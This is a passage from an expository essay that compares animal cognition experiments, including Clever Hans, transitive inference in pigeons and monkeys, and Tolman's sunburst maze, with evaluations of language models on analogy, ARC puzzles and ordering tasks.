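The cue also explained Hans's mistakes. He was often wrong by one, and sometimes he started another tap and then drew his hoof back. Pfungst could produce these errors by moving his head slightly too early or too late. Hans was accurate when the questioner stood up to three and a half metres away, but got nothing right beyond four and a half. This is what we would expect if he was watching for a tiny movement rather than doing sums.

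Questioners didn't have to be dishonest to give Hans these cues. In a laboratory, Pfungst played the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people concentrated on numbers. All but two made the same kind of head movement, usually by less than a millimetre, and very few noticed that they had moved.

Pfungst concluded that Hans was far better than most people at seeing slight movements, could watch for them for a long time, and had learned to link a few of them to movements of his own. He found no sign that Hans could count. He warned against generalising from one domesticated horse, and did not conclude that animals are machines.

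Von Osten had maintained his view by explaining away Hans's failures, calling him stubborn when he insisted that two times two was five. He also taught in a strict order and never asked about anything he had not yet covered. Pfungst thought that Hans would easily have given the logarithm of 1,000 if von Osten had asked for it. Experimenters should be suspicious when a subject correctly answers a question about something it had no way of learning.

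More than a century after Clever Hans, Beran (2012) complained in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that too many animal studies were still passing peer review without proper controls for cues.

Some animals pass such controls. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* analyses how Kanzi, a bonobo, responded to 660 spoken commands. From the 245th onwards, the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror. The analysis uses pairs of commands in which a change of word order called for a different action. In 17 of these pairs, Kanzi could not see the speaker for either command. He got both commands right in 11 of the 17, one right in five and neither right in one. The mirror ruled out the cue that had fooled von Osten, but not every possible cue, because other people still took part in some of the commands.

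### Memorised displays

A subject that has memorised the answers doesn't need cues. The chimpanzees in Farrer's 1967 matching study had memorised which picture to choose in each display, so hiding the experimenter would not have revealed this. Hiding the picture they were supposed to match could have, because a chimpanzee that was matching would then have to guess, while one that had memorised the displays could still choose correctly.

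Rane and colleagues report that pigeons in a 2008 study by Bodily, Katz and Wright memorised a set of 24 pictures but learned a general matching rule from as many as 768. The birds could score highly on the training pictures either way. A better test is to show them new pictures, where the rule still works but memorised responses don't.

The pictures also have to be new to the animal, not just to the experimenter. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes pigeons that learned to match red and green and then did reasonably well with yellow and blue. Pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the birds may have responded to the new colours as if they were the old ones, rather than applying a general rule.

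Language models could have the same problem on a much larger scale. Mitchell lists both contamination and what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model that has never seen the exact question pieces together an answer from similar ones. Removing exact copies from the training data would not prevent this, just as using yellow and blue did not give the pigeons a truly new test.

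### Matching the controls

Each of these controls has a counterpart for language models.

| Rival explanation | Control with an animal | Control with a language model | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questioner gives the answer away | Use a questioner who does not know it, or hide the questioner | Remove hints from the prompt and shuffle the answer options | Memorised answers |
| The subject has memorised the items | Show new pictures | Use items written after training ended | Approximate retrieval |
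| The new items resemble old ones | Choose pictures that the animal sees as different | Change the names, wording or symbols | A heuristic that ignores wording |
| The subject follows a habit that usually works | Reward a different rule | State a new rule in the prompt | A heuristic that also fits the new rule |

A prompt can contain a hint that its writer never noticed. For example, the correct option may usually be the longest, or the wording of a question may invite a "yes". Someone who writes prompts without seeing the answers is in much the same position as a questioner who could not see the number on Pfungst's card.

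Changing the rule is easier with a language model than with an animal, because the experimenter can explain the new rule in a sentence instead of retraining the subject. But the model then has to understand the explanation and follow it, an auxiliary demand that became important in a dispute about analogies.

### The letter-string dispute

If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to? Most people say *pqrt*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised puzzles like this to study analogy in a simple setting. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than people on three of four sets of analogy problems, including letter strings, and came close on the fourth.

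The ordinary alphabet appears in order throughout the training data, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. Mitchell describes how she and Martha Lewis tested this by changing the order of the letters in some problems and replacing letters with symbols such as % and & in others. For example, if *q* and *t* trade places, part of the alphabet runs *p, t, r, s, q, u*. The string *ptrs* should then change to *ptrq*, because *q* now follows *s*, but a model that relied on the ordinary alphabet would write *ptrt*.

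People did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models that Lewis and Mitchell tested did substantially worse on the altered ones. Lewis and Mitchell saw a similar pattern in most cases when they altered Webb's number puzzles and story analogies. Damian Hodel and Jevin West also found that changing the letter-string problems made GPT models do worse.

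Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy, because a model has to work out the positions of letters in an unfamiliar list. Language models of the time were bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code to find the positions, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

This reply weakens the argument that the models failed because they lacked the ability, since they may have understood the analogy and lost their place in the alphabet. It does not remove the difference that Lewis and Mitchell found, because people solved the problems without writing code. Whether GPT-4 passed depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with a tool. The GPT models in this dispute are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

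### What a correct answer to an altered item rules out

A model that does well on altered alphabets can't be recalling the exact answers. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to order the alphabet, so a fully shuffled one is almost certainly not in the training data.

However, a heuristic can still work when the alphabet is shuffled. Consider the rule "copy the string, then replace its last character with the next one in the printed alphabet". This works for *pqrs* in any alphabet, including one made of symbols. But if *abc* changes to *abd*, many people would say that *iijjkk* should change to *iijjll*, because they see three pairs of letters and change the last pair. The heuristic gives *iijjkl*, so a string with doubled letters could expose it.

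As with the story about Anna's key, the experimenter has to think of the heuristic before writing an item that could expose it, which is hard when models can use features that people would never consider. One way to get ideas is to ask the model what rule it followed.

### Right answers and unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with ConceptARC, the set of grid puzzles from Mitchell's group, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. ConceptARC is a simpler relative of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 test grids, built around 16 concepts such as "above and below".

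Early language models were poor at these grid puzzles. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), reported an earlier result in which people got 91 percent right and GPT-4 got 25 percent. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 had caught up with people, who score 73 percent on their first attempts. Beger and colleagues asked o3 and two other 2025 models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They then judged whether each stated rule used the concept the puzzle's designers intended.

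| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, as a share of correct grids | Unintended or wrong rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. One person stated this rule, but Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and Claude had found a pattern in the digits. The experimenters meant the digits to be arbitrary labels, but they provided an unintended cue, as von Osten's head movements had.

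In another puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the space around it. That heuristic fits the examples and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so testing more grids of the same kind would not have exposed it.

The comparison of about 70 percent for the models and 90 percent for people leaves out the human rules that were missing or unclear. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 74 percent, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than it looks. People saw coloured pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts with digits.

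When the models had to work from pictures, the error was in the opposite direction. In its best setting, o3 produced correct grids 29 percent of the time but the intended rule 40 percent of the time, so grid accuracy alone would have underestimated how often it found the rule.

Beger and colleagues also tried removing the numerical cue. They gave GPT-5.2, a later model, the public evaluation puzzles from ARC and its successor in two versions, which differed only in whether they used the usual digits or symbols such as ! and @. GPT-5.2 did substantially worse with symbols in both runs. It may have used the order of the digits, or training on ARC puzzles may have made it better at reading that format. In either case, its usual score partly depended on a detail that should not have mattered. The symbols could also have been harder to process for some unrelated reason, so this preliminary result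 does not show that GPT-5.2 lacked the rules.

### Using a rule in more than one way

A stated rule is still a self-report, and a model might describe a rule correctly without being able to use it flexibly. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) therefore tested five uses of each ARC rule. A model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether new examples follow it, create its own example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

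The five models tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models. On 400 public ARC puzzles, they produced the right grid 63 to 89 percent of the time, but succeeded at all five uses on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that passed each use 85 percent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44).

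A more direct test of robustness used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed the tests of all five uses of the rule. The researchers gave it ten new sets of tests on the same rules, and it failed at least one set on 15 of the puzzles, so passing once had not shown that it could use a rule reliably.

The models also contradicted rules that they had correctly written as programs. When a model's program was right but its answer on another use of the rule was wrong, the two agreed only 21 percent of the time. A low figure is almost guaranteed, since a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, but the result does show that a model can get a rule right on one occasion and go wrong with it on another. The researchers ran each use in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time and may sometimes have reached a different rule rather than misapplied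 the same one.

Scores on public ARC puzzles may be inflated because at least some of these models probably trained on the puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore wrote 50 new ones, on which the models passed all five uses only 1 to 8 percent of the time. This is like showing a pigeon new pictures. But the researchers estimated that the new puzzles were also harder, so the drop from the public set can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

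The study also lacks a proper human score for comparison. Two or three team members tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them produced the right grid. They did not have to pass all five uses. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort and might have done better with more time.

For some models, even the scores on single uses need to be compared with a baseline. In the judging task, a model had to classify five examples correctly to pass a puzzle, and most of the examples were faulty. A model that called every example faulty would have passed 16 percent of the new puzzles. Gemini passed 19 percent and MiniMax M2.5, one of the Chinese models, passed 14 percent, so neither result is good evidence that the model could recognise the rule.

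The researchers have since published the 50 puzzles so that others can use them. Developers can now also train models on them, so a later model's high score could be doubted for the same reason as a high score on the public set.

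## Transitive inference in pigeons, monkeys and transformers

A person who hears that Ann is taller than Bea and that Bea is taller than Cat can conclude that Ann is taller than Cat without seeing the two together. Psychologists call this transitive inference. One way to do it is to represent the three people in order along a line, which is a very small world model, and read the answer from their positions. Researchers have argued for decades about whether pigeons and monkeys use such a model, and several groups have now adapted the animal tests for language models and for small transformers built for the purpose.

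### The n-term task

Experimenters can't describe an order to a pigeon in words, so they teach it with rewards. Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* describes a transitive inference test with five photographs. The pigeon sees two at a time and earns food for choosing hands (A) over a classroom (B), the classroom over bushes (C), the bushes over a highway (D), and the highway over a sunset (E). Once it gets all four pairs right, the experimenter shows it the classroom and the highway, B and D, which it has never seen together. A bird that has put the photos in order should choose the classroom. Monkeys, rats, pigeons, fish and wasps have passed some form of this test, which researchers call the n-term task, where n is the number of items.

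The test leaves out pairs that include A or E, because choosing A always earned food and choosing E never did. A bird could pick A over C, or C over E, just from how often each item had earned food. With three or four items, every new pair includes an end item. Lazareva, Gazes and colleagues (2020) explain in *Associative models fail to characterize transitive inference performance in rhesus monkeys* that an experimenter therefore needs at least five items, trained as four pairs. A five-item list provides only one useful test pair, BD, while a seven-item list provides six.

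### Passing without an order

Choosing B was rewarded when it was paired with C but not with A, and choosing D was rewarded when it was paired with E but not with C. B and D therefore each have a direct reward rate of one half, so a preference for B over D seems at first to require more than a record of rewards.

In 1991 a team led by Lorenzo von Fersen proposed a way around this, which Allen, in *Transitive inference in animals*, describes. When two pictures appear together, some of the winning picture's value may rub off on the losing one. This is called value transfer, and B benefits more from it because its winning partner is A, which never loses. Suppose that each losing item gains 0.2 of its winning partner's direct rate:

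| Item | Direct reward rate | Gain from winning partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.6 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.1 |

An animal that picks the item with the higher total will choose B over D and pass the test, even though it stores only five separate numbers and no record of which item comes between which. The totals for C and D are equal, so the animal would have to learn that training pair in some other way.

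Value transfer happens in pigeons. Allen reports an experiment by Thomas Zentall and Lou Sherburne in which pigeons learned two unconnected pairs. Choosing A over B was always rewarded, choosing C over D was rewarded half the time, and choosing B or D was never rewarded. The training did not put the four items in an order, but the pigeons still tended to choose B over D. Under Halina's narrower version of Morgan's canon, researchers should therefore rule out value transfer before crediting a pigeon with an ordered list.

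A longer list makes that easier. With seven items, Allen suggests testing C against E, whose winning partners, B and D, have the same direct rate. Both totals are 0.6, so a simple value account predicts that the animal will choose each item equally often. A defender of the account could reply that value passes further down the list, so that each loser gains 0.2 of its partner's total rather than of its partner's direct rate. The totals for B to F then become 0.7, 0.64, 0.628, 0.6256 and 0.6251. These are in the right order, but B exceeds D by 0.072, C exceeds E by 0.014 and D exceeds F by only 0.003. An animal that chose correctly about equally often on all three pairs is very unlikely to be relying on these totals.

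### Setting the rewards against the order

A more direct method is to make the size of the rewards conflict with the order of the list, as Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019) did with rhesus macaques in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*. For example, suppose that a correct choice of A earns one drop of juice, B two, and so on up to six for F. B and F are each correct in half of their pairs, so B earns an average of one drop and F an average of three. A monkey that followed average reward would choose F over B. The monkeys in the experiment nevertheless learned to choose by list order.

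This result counts against any account in which expected reward alone drives the choice. It counts less against an account in which the animal registers only whether it was rewarded, not how much. Testing that account requires changing how often the choice of an item is rewarded. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, began each seven-item list with a block of trials on F and G alone, so that choosing F was rewarded many times before the monkey had seen the other items. An associative account predicts that these extra rewards will disrupt the learning of the list, but they did not. The monkeys came to expect that new pictures would beat F. They had done many sessions by then and could have learned that the opening pair always comes from the bottom of the list, which is itself knowledge about the order. People who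 were new to the task favoured F briefly and then stopped.

Lazareva and colleagues tested the value accounts by fitting two associative models to the full training history of each of 12 macaques, then using the fitted values to predict the monkeys' choices on new pairs. On pairs without an end item, the better model predicted scores below chance, but the monkeys scored well above it. The team also examined an experiment in which monkeys learned two separate seven-item lists, then a single pair that placed the bottom of the first list above the top of the second. The model correctly predicted choices between the lists, but not choices within the second list.

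Pigeons are less consistent. Lazareva and colleagues describe earlier work in which pigeons had extra trials on D and E, which gave D many more wins. Some birds then switched to D in the BD test, as a value account predicts, but others kept choosing B. In *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018) gave pigeons extra trials on C and D instead, and the birds still preferred B to D. However, those trials also gave D more losses, so a value account doesn't clearly predict a switch. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, honey bees trained with odours showed no preference between B and D. The same task may well measure different processes in different species, or different mixtures of processes in different birds.

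There is also positive evidence that macaques learn the order of a list. *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques* (Jensen, Altschul and colleagues, 2013) describes one task in which a monkey had to touch all the pictures on a screen in sequence and another in which it chose between two. Monkeys that had learned a list in one task did better with the same list in the other from the first trials. *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* (Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm that could produce such knowledge. The algorithm gives each picture an uncertain position along a line and adjusts every position after every trial, including those of pictures not on the screen.

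Placing items in order along a line is different from reasoning logically. Popular Science reports that species that pass the n-term task often fail a related one, in which they learn that A goes with B and B goes with C and then have to match A with C. Some animals also don't need long training. Allen describes chickens that watched a stranger fight a bird they already knew as their superior. They never attacked a stranger that won, a caution they could not have learned from rewards of their own, but were much more likely to attack one that lost.

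### The symbolic distance effect

All these experiments test whether the animal chooses correctly. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this success testing. They recommend signature testing, which prioritizes the search for telltale errors and biases.

The best-known finding in transitive inference is the symbolic distance effect. Monkeys and people are more accurate, and often faster, when the two items are further apart in the order, so B against F is easier than B against D. This is what we would expect if the subject compares two imprecisely remembered positions on a line. Step-by-step reasoning should make distant pairs harder, because a longer chain has more chances for error. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives both predictions.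 As an illustration with made-up error rates, each remembered position could be off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 places, while each step in the chain could succeed 90 percent of the time, with a guess if any step fails.

| Places apart | Comparing blurry positions | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% correct | 95% correct |
| 2 | 83% | 91% |
| 3 | 92% | 86% |
| 4 | 97% | 83% |

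Lazareva and colleagues note that every transitive inference test with primates has found the distance effect, and that their associative models failed to predict it. Researchers normally test pigeons with five-item lists, which can't show the effect because BD is the only test pair.

However, the effect doesn't prove that a subject represents the order explicitly. Allen reports that in 2001 Carlo De Lillo and colleagues trained a simple neural network on the five-item task using only error correction. The network chose B over D, and they said it also showed the distance effect and the advantage for end items.

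### GPT-4o on the same task

Rane and colleagues chose transitive inference as the test case for their principles. In their first experiment, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, prompts that listed six relations between neighbours in a seven-item order. They then asked about every possible pair. Some prompts used the words "bigger than" and others the sign ">". The second experiment copied the animal procedure. In each of 60 training trials, GPT-4o chose between two neutral words and was told whether it was correct.

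| Materials | How GPT-4o learned the order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animal names, from largest to smallest | The prompt stated it | 0.97 |
| Random strings of eight characters | The prompt stated it | 0.92 |
| Animal names in reverse order of size | The prompt stated it | 0.78 |
| Neutral words | Feedback after each choice | 0.40, roughly chance |

The random strings are the best control for stored knowledge, because GPT-4o can't have learned in training which of two random strings is bigger. A score of 0.92 means that it could usually work out the answer from the prompt. The reversed animals were harder than the random strings, which suggests that the model's stored knowledge about animals interfered with its use of the information in the prompt.

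Accuracy in the first experiment rose with distance, and Rane and colleagues compare this with the effect in animals. But they asked about every pair, including those with end items. In a seven-item list, two of the six neighbouring pairs include an end item, while every pair of items five or six places apart does. A model can solve pairs with an end item by noticing that one item never appears on the smaller side of a relation, so the rise may partly be an end-item effect. Excluding these pairs is a useful precaution with language models, just as it is with pigeons.

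### A missing ability or an unsuitable test?

GPT-4o learned each pair of neutral words within three to five trials and then scored 0.40 on the new pairs. Rane and colleagues conclude that it lacks a general ability to make transitive inferences.

The other results make that hard to accept as it stands. GPT-4o usually succeeded with random strings when the prompt used a relation that is transitive by definition. In the trial-by-trial task, it was not told that the words had an order, and rewarded choices need not form one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock does not beat paper. Guez made this objection to the animal experiments in *Transitive or not* (2013), arguing that most n-term tasks never give the subject an explicit ordered relation, so both success and failure on them are ambiguous.

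According to the methods section in the submitted version of the paper, the test pairs avoided the ends of the list. But the results cover distances of two to six places, and the inner items that are furthest apart, B and F, are separated by only four. If the test did include end items, GPT-4o also failed on pairs like A and G, which it could have solved from past feedback alone. Its problem would then be with applying anything it had learned to a new pair, rather than with transitivity in particular.

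The 0.40 does show a difference in behaviour. Monkeys and many pigeons treat rewarded pairs as parts of an order without instruction, and GPT-4o did not. Two simple controls would help show whether it was able to. One would tell the model that the words are ranked and change nothing else. The other would let it reason in writing before each choice. No published study seems to do either, or to repeat the trial-by-trial task with a current model, so the figure describes one model, now several generations old.

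### Learning in weights and learning in context

GPT-4o also learned its pairs differently from an animal, which weakens the comparison. It learned them within a single conversation, which didn't change its weights, whereas a pigeon may need months to learn its pairs, and the learning presumably leaves lasting changes in its brain. A network that learns the pairs during training would be a closer parallel to the pigeon.

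Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers in both ways. For learning in weights, they kept seven images in the same order throughout training and trained the network only on neighbouring pairs. The network then scored above chance on unseen pairs at every distance. Like animals, it did better on pairs that were further apart in the order and on pairs that included an end item.

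To study learning in context, the researchers shuffled the order for every training example. Each example listed all the neighbouring pairs with their answers and then asked about one of them. These networks became very accurate on neighbouring pairs but made no transitive inferences. They did beat chance on new pairs with an end item, but those pairs don't require transitive inference. Training only required the networks to find the matching pair earlier in the sequence and copy its answer, and the researchers found attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry out attention, that did this.

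Copying would explain why GPT-4o learned its pairs so quickly and then guessed on the new ones. This is only a hypothesis, because nobody has looked for such heads in GPT-4o during this task, and its training was far more varied.

Networks can learn to infer in context with suitable training. When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in the training questions, the networks solved new ones, but without a distance effect. When they first trained networks to fit straight-line relations between numbers, the networks made transitive inferences and showed the effect. Similarly, six of seven full-size language models that could answer only yes or no did better when prompted to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle.

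### How an order can form from neighbours

It may seem surprising that a network trained only on neighbours should learn an order at all. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, offers an explanation for a simplified network. The network represents each item i as a vector hᵢ and reads a score sᵢ from it along one fixed direction. To get the neighbours right, each score must exceed the one before it by some margin γ. Training also includes weight decay, a steady pressure to keep the numbers in the vectors small. The network therefore has to

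minimise Σ‖hᵢ‖² subject to sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Any part of a vector perpendicular to the scoring direction makes the vector longer without changing its score, so weight decay removes it. That leaves all the items on a line, and the shortest vectors that keep neighbours separated by the margin are evenly spaced around zero. With five items and a margin of 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The second and fourth items differ by 2, twice the gap between neighbours, although the network has never compared them. The order and the distance effect both come from learning the neighbouring pairs with the shortest possible vectors.

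Singh trained small transformers on lists of 10, 15 and 20 items and found that the networks represented the items along a line, ordered by rank. With 15 items, positions on the line correlated with true ranks at 0.96. The networks' confidence rose with the distance between items, even when the networks made almost no errors. The line did not form without weight decay, and it deteriorated if training went on too long.

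Singh also looked for lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The correlation was about 0.81 for the digits and 0.41 for the months. Singh attributes the lower correlation for months to the calendar being a circle, but with only 12 months, a correlation of 0.41 could easily be due to chance. An earlier study, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), found a distance effect in a language model's confidence about the sizes of animals and numbers, but not about the order of months or letters. The alphabet isn't circular, so circularity can't be the whole explanation. Singh did not intervene on the line in either kind of network, so these results don't show that the models use it.

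Real orders often have exceptions, such as a weak team that always beats one particular strong team. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, worked out what a simple learning system does with one. For a pair it has never seen, its answer depends only on the difference between two learned ranks, rⱼ − rₖ. For a pair it was trained on, the answer is a mixture:

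m·y + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ)

Here y is the answer the system was taught, +1 or −1, and m is the weight it gives to memory. Suppose y is +1 for an exception, while the ranks alone would give −0.5. If m is 0.6, the result is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the system gets the exception right. If m is 0.3, the result is 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, so the system gets it wrong.

A single system can therefore hold both an order and a small look-up table. The theory also makes the two sides of the animal debate harder to tell apart. A rank and a value are each one number attached to an item, and a subject that picks the higher number behaves the same way whatever we call it. The monkey experiments tested where the number comes from, and found that it did not simply follow how large or how frequent an item's rewards had been.

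Cheng and Lippl's theory also predicts errors. If nine teams are ranked but the sixth unexpectedly beats the fourth, a system that memorises this exception can rank the third team below the seventh, although neither is part of the exception. The researchers fine-tuned four small language models on made-up leagues and similar materials. The models generalised to new pairs when a ranking had no exceptions. When it had one, they were still mostly right about pairs on the same side of the exception, but some models systematically misranked pairs that spanned it, as predicted.

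### People and models compared

Russin and colleagues tested people, small transformers and language models on closely matched problems. They distinguish a geometric strategy, which compares learned positions on a line, from an algebraic one, which works through the stated relations step by step. They expected a system capable of both to use the geometric strategy for familiar orders and the algebraic one for new orders, which would reverse the distance effect.

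In one experiment, 40 people learned which of seven pictures some aliens preferred. When they answered from memory, they were more accurate on distant pairs than on close ones. When they saw new pictures with the relations displayed, they were less accurate and slower on distant pairs.

The researchers then gave 22 open-weight language models familiar orders, such as countries by population, and new ones, such as people's names with stated differences in height. The models generally showed the usual distance effect on familiar orders. On new ones, the effect reversed in 15 of the 18 models in the main comparison. When the models could reason in writing, they generally needed more reasoning for distant pairs.

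This seems to conflict with the results for GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose with distance even on random strings. Russin and colleagues mention the GPT-4o finding but don't explain it. One difference is that they used 11 items and analysed only the middle seven, so the end items could not make accuracy rise with distance. Nobody has tested whether this explains the apparent conflict.

Most models also did worse when the stated order contradicted the real one than when the two agreed, which confirmed that prior knowledge interferes. Written reasoning usually improved their scores. GPT-4o's lower accuracy on reversed animals is consistent with this interference.

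The researchers intervened on one of the models, Qwen3-32B, to test whether the strategies depend on different mechanisms. They first erased the direction in its activations that encoded rank. The model got worse at recalling which US states have more people, but it could still reason from relations in the prompt. They then disabled the 32 of its 4,096 attention heads that attended most to the stated relations during reasoning. This made the model worse at reasoning but hardly changed its recall.

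The parallels with humans are looser. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex can't put names in order when the statements relating them are given out of order, much like a model without those heads. In another study, people who learned a list after taking midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, did better on new pairs. Disabling small transformers' context-reading heads during learning also improved their performance on new pairs. But the drug study had only 11 people in each group, and midazolam affects much of the brain, so it is a far less selective intervention than disabling chosen heads.

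### From a shared signature to a shared mechanism

Finding a distance effect in both a macaque and a transformer doesn't show that they have much in common, because anything that compares noisy quantities will produce one. A kitchen scale with a shaky needle, for example, ranks a melon and a grape correctly every time but sometimes gets two similar apples the wrong way round. The effect does make some explanations less likely for both the macaque and the transformer. If they stored each pair separately, there would be no reason for distant pairs to be easier, and if they reasoned step by step, distant pairs should be harder.

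A reversal is more informative, because neither the scale nor a system that only compares positions on a line can produce one. Changing from familiar orders to new ones reverses the effect in people and in most of the language models, so it is reasonable to think that both switch between two broadly similar procedures. The steps would be similar, though neurons and attention heads may carry them out differently. Russin and colleagues know of no other animal that has shown the reversal. It may be that no other animal reasons this way, or that nobody has found a way to give a monkey a new order all at once.

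The interventions on Qwen3-32B support the stronger conclusion that it has a world model by the definition used here, though of a very small part of the world. It has an internal line that preserves the order of the states by population, and its answers get worse when researchers erase the line. These results don't show what kind of learning produced the line in monkeys, because simple association and a richer representation of relations can both put items in a single order. Russin and colleagues suggest that telling the two apart may require orders with two or more dimensions, where the subject needs something more like a map.

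## Cognitive maps: rats in mazes and language models on street grids

A floor plan has two dimensions, whereas an order on a line has one. A subject that knows the floor plan can find its way between two places without having travelled from one to the other. In the 1940s the American psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats carry such plans, which he called cognitive maps, in their heads.

Most American psychologists of the time explained a rat's run through a maze as a chain of habits. A corner triggers a turn, the turn brings another corner into view, and that corner triggers the next turn. Experiments on latent learning (learning that stays hidden until the animal has a reason to use it) had already cast doubt on this account. In the best-known one, which Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, some hungry rats found food at the end of a maze every day, while others found nothing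 for the first ten days and kept wandering into dead ends. Once food appeared on the eleventh day, the second group's errors soon fell to about the level of the first group's. These rats must have learned a good deal about the maze before they found food there. But they could have learned only which corridor follows which, not a plan of the whole maze.

### The sunburst maze

In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tried to separate these two possibilities. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes how 56 rats learned to cross a table and follow a long raised path around several right-angled bends to food. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. After each rat had made five full runs, the experimenters blocked the path just beyond the table and added 18 straight paths that fanned out like the rays of the sun. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the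 food had been. A rat that knew only a sequence of turns would have had no particular reason to choose it.

Of the 53 rats that ran to the end of a path, 19 chose path 6. With 12 paths in the analysis, four or five would have chosen it by chance. Path 1, at the edge of the fan on the food's side of the room, came next with nine. All the rats tried the blocked path first, and they took about three and a half minutes on average to choose another. The experimenters left six short paths on the far side out of the analysis and gave rats that chose one of them a second choice, which biased the count towards the food.

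A simpler explanation is that the rats headed for the lamp, a strategy known as beaconing, which does not require representing how places are related. Tolman's team replied that the lamp had a reflector and pointed down the old path, so the rats could not see it straight on from the new ones. But the rats explored several paths before choosing, and could have picked the one where the light looked most familiar.

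Tolman's team did not run the obvious control of moving the lamp away from the food. Others did later, and their rats did not follow the light, though people in virtual versions of the maze often followed it. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, found that people with no distinctive cue near the goal did not choose the most direct corridor.

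A rat might also recognise other objects near the food from a new angle. A year later, Ritchie, working in Tolman's laboratory, found that rats in a different maze were finding their way by their home cages, which stood in the same room.

The rat could instead use path integration, keeping track of its own movements. An animal that has gone three metres north and four metres east can work out that its starting point is five metres away in a straight line, even in the dark. Adding up the bends of the old path would similarly give the direction of the food. In a later study, four blind rats took the shortcut. But small errors in this tracking should lead some rats to choose paths next to the correct one, and Tolman's rats chose the neighbours of path 6 less often than chance would predict.

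None of these explanations fits the original result well, and that result may be a fluke. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 47 experiments from 13 studies, including Tolman's, and found that subjects preferred the shortcut in only 17 percent. In 32 percent they preferred a path right beside the blocked one, and in 26 percent they had no clear preference.

These failures don't show that the subjects lacked a map. Wilson and Wilson also asked people to point to the goal, and Duvelle and Grieves report that the group that most often took the shortcut pointed no better than the others. A maze that suddenly has 18 new paths may also make a rat anxious or curious rather than hungry. The test therefore places an auxiliary demand on the rat, which has to keep looking for food in a strange place.

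### What a shortcut has to exclude

Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, turned these doubts into a standard for the whole field. Before crediting an animal with a map on the strength of a shortcut, researchers must show that

1. the animal has never taken the route before,
2. it is not using path integration, and
3. it is not recognising familiar landmarks from a new angle and moving towards them.

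Bennett found no study of any species, including humans, that had ruled out all of these explanations. In one experiment, chimpanzees watched someone hide food around an enclosure and later took their own shortcuts to collect it. But they knew the enclosure, so they could have walked to a familiar landmark near each hiding place and looked for the food from there.

Bennett's conclusion depends on Tolman's definition, under which an animal has a cognitive map if it can take novel shortcuts. The psychologist Randy Gallistel used the term for any representation an animal has of space, so even following a remembered route would count. Bennett thought this disagreement had made the term useless and recommended dropping it.

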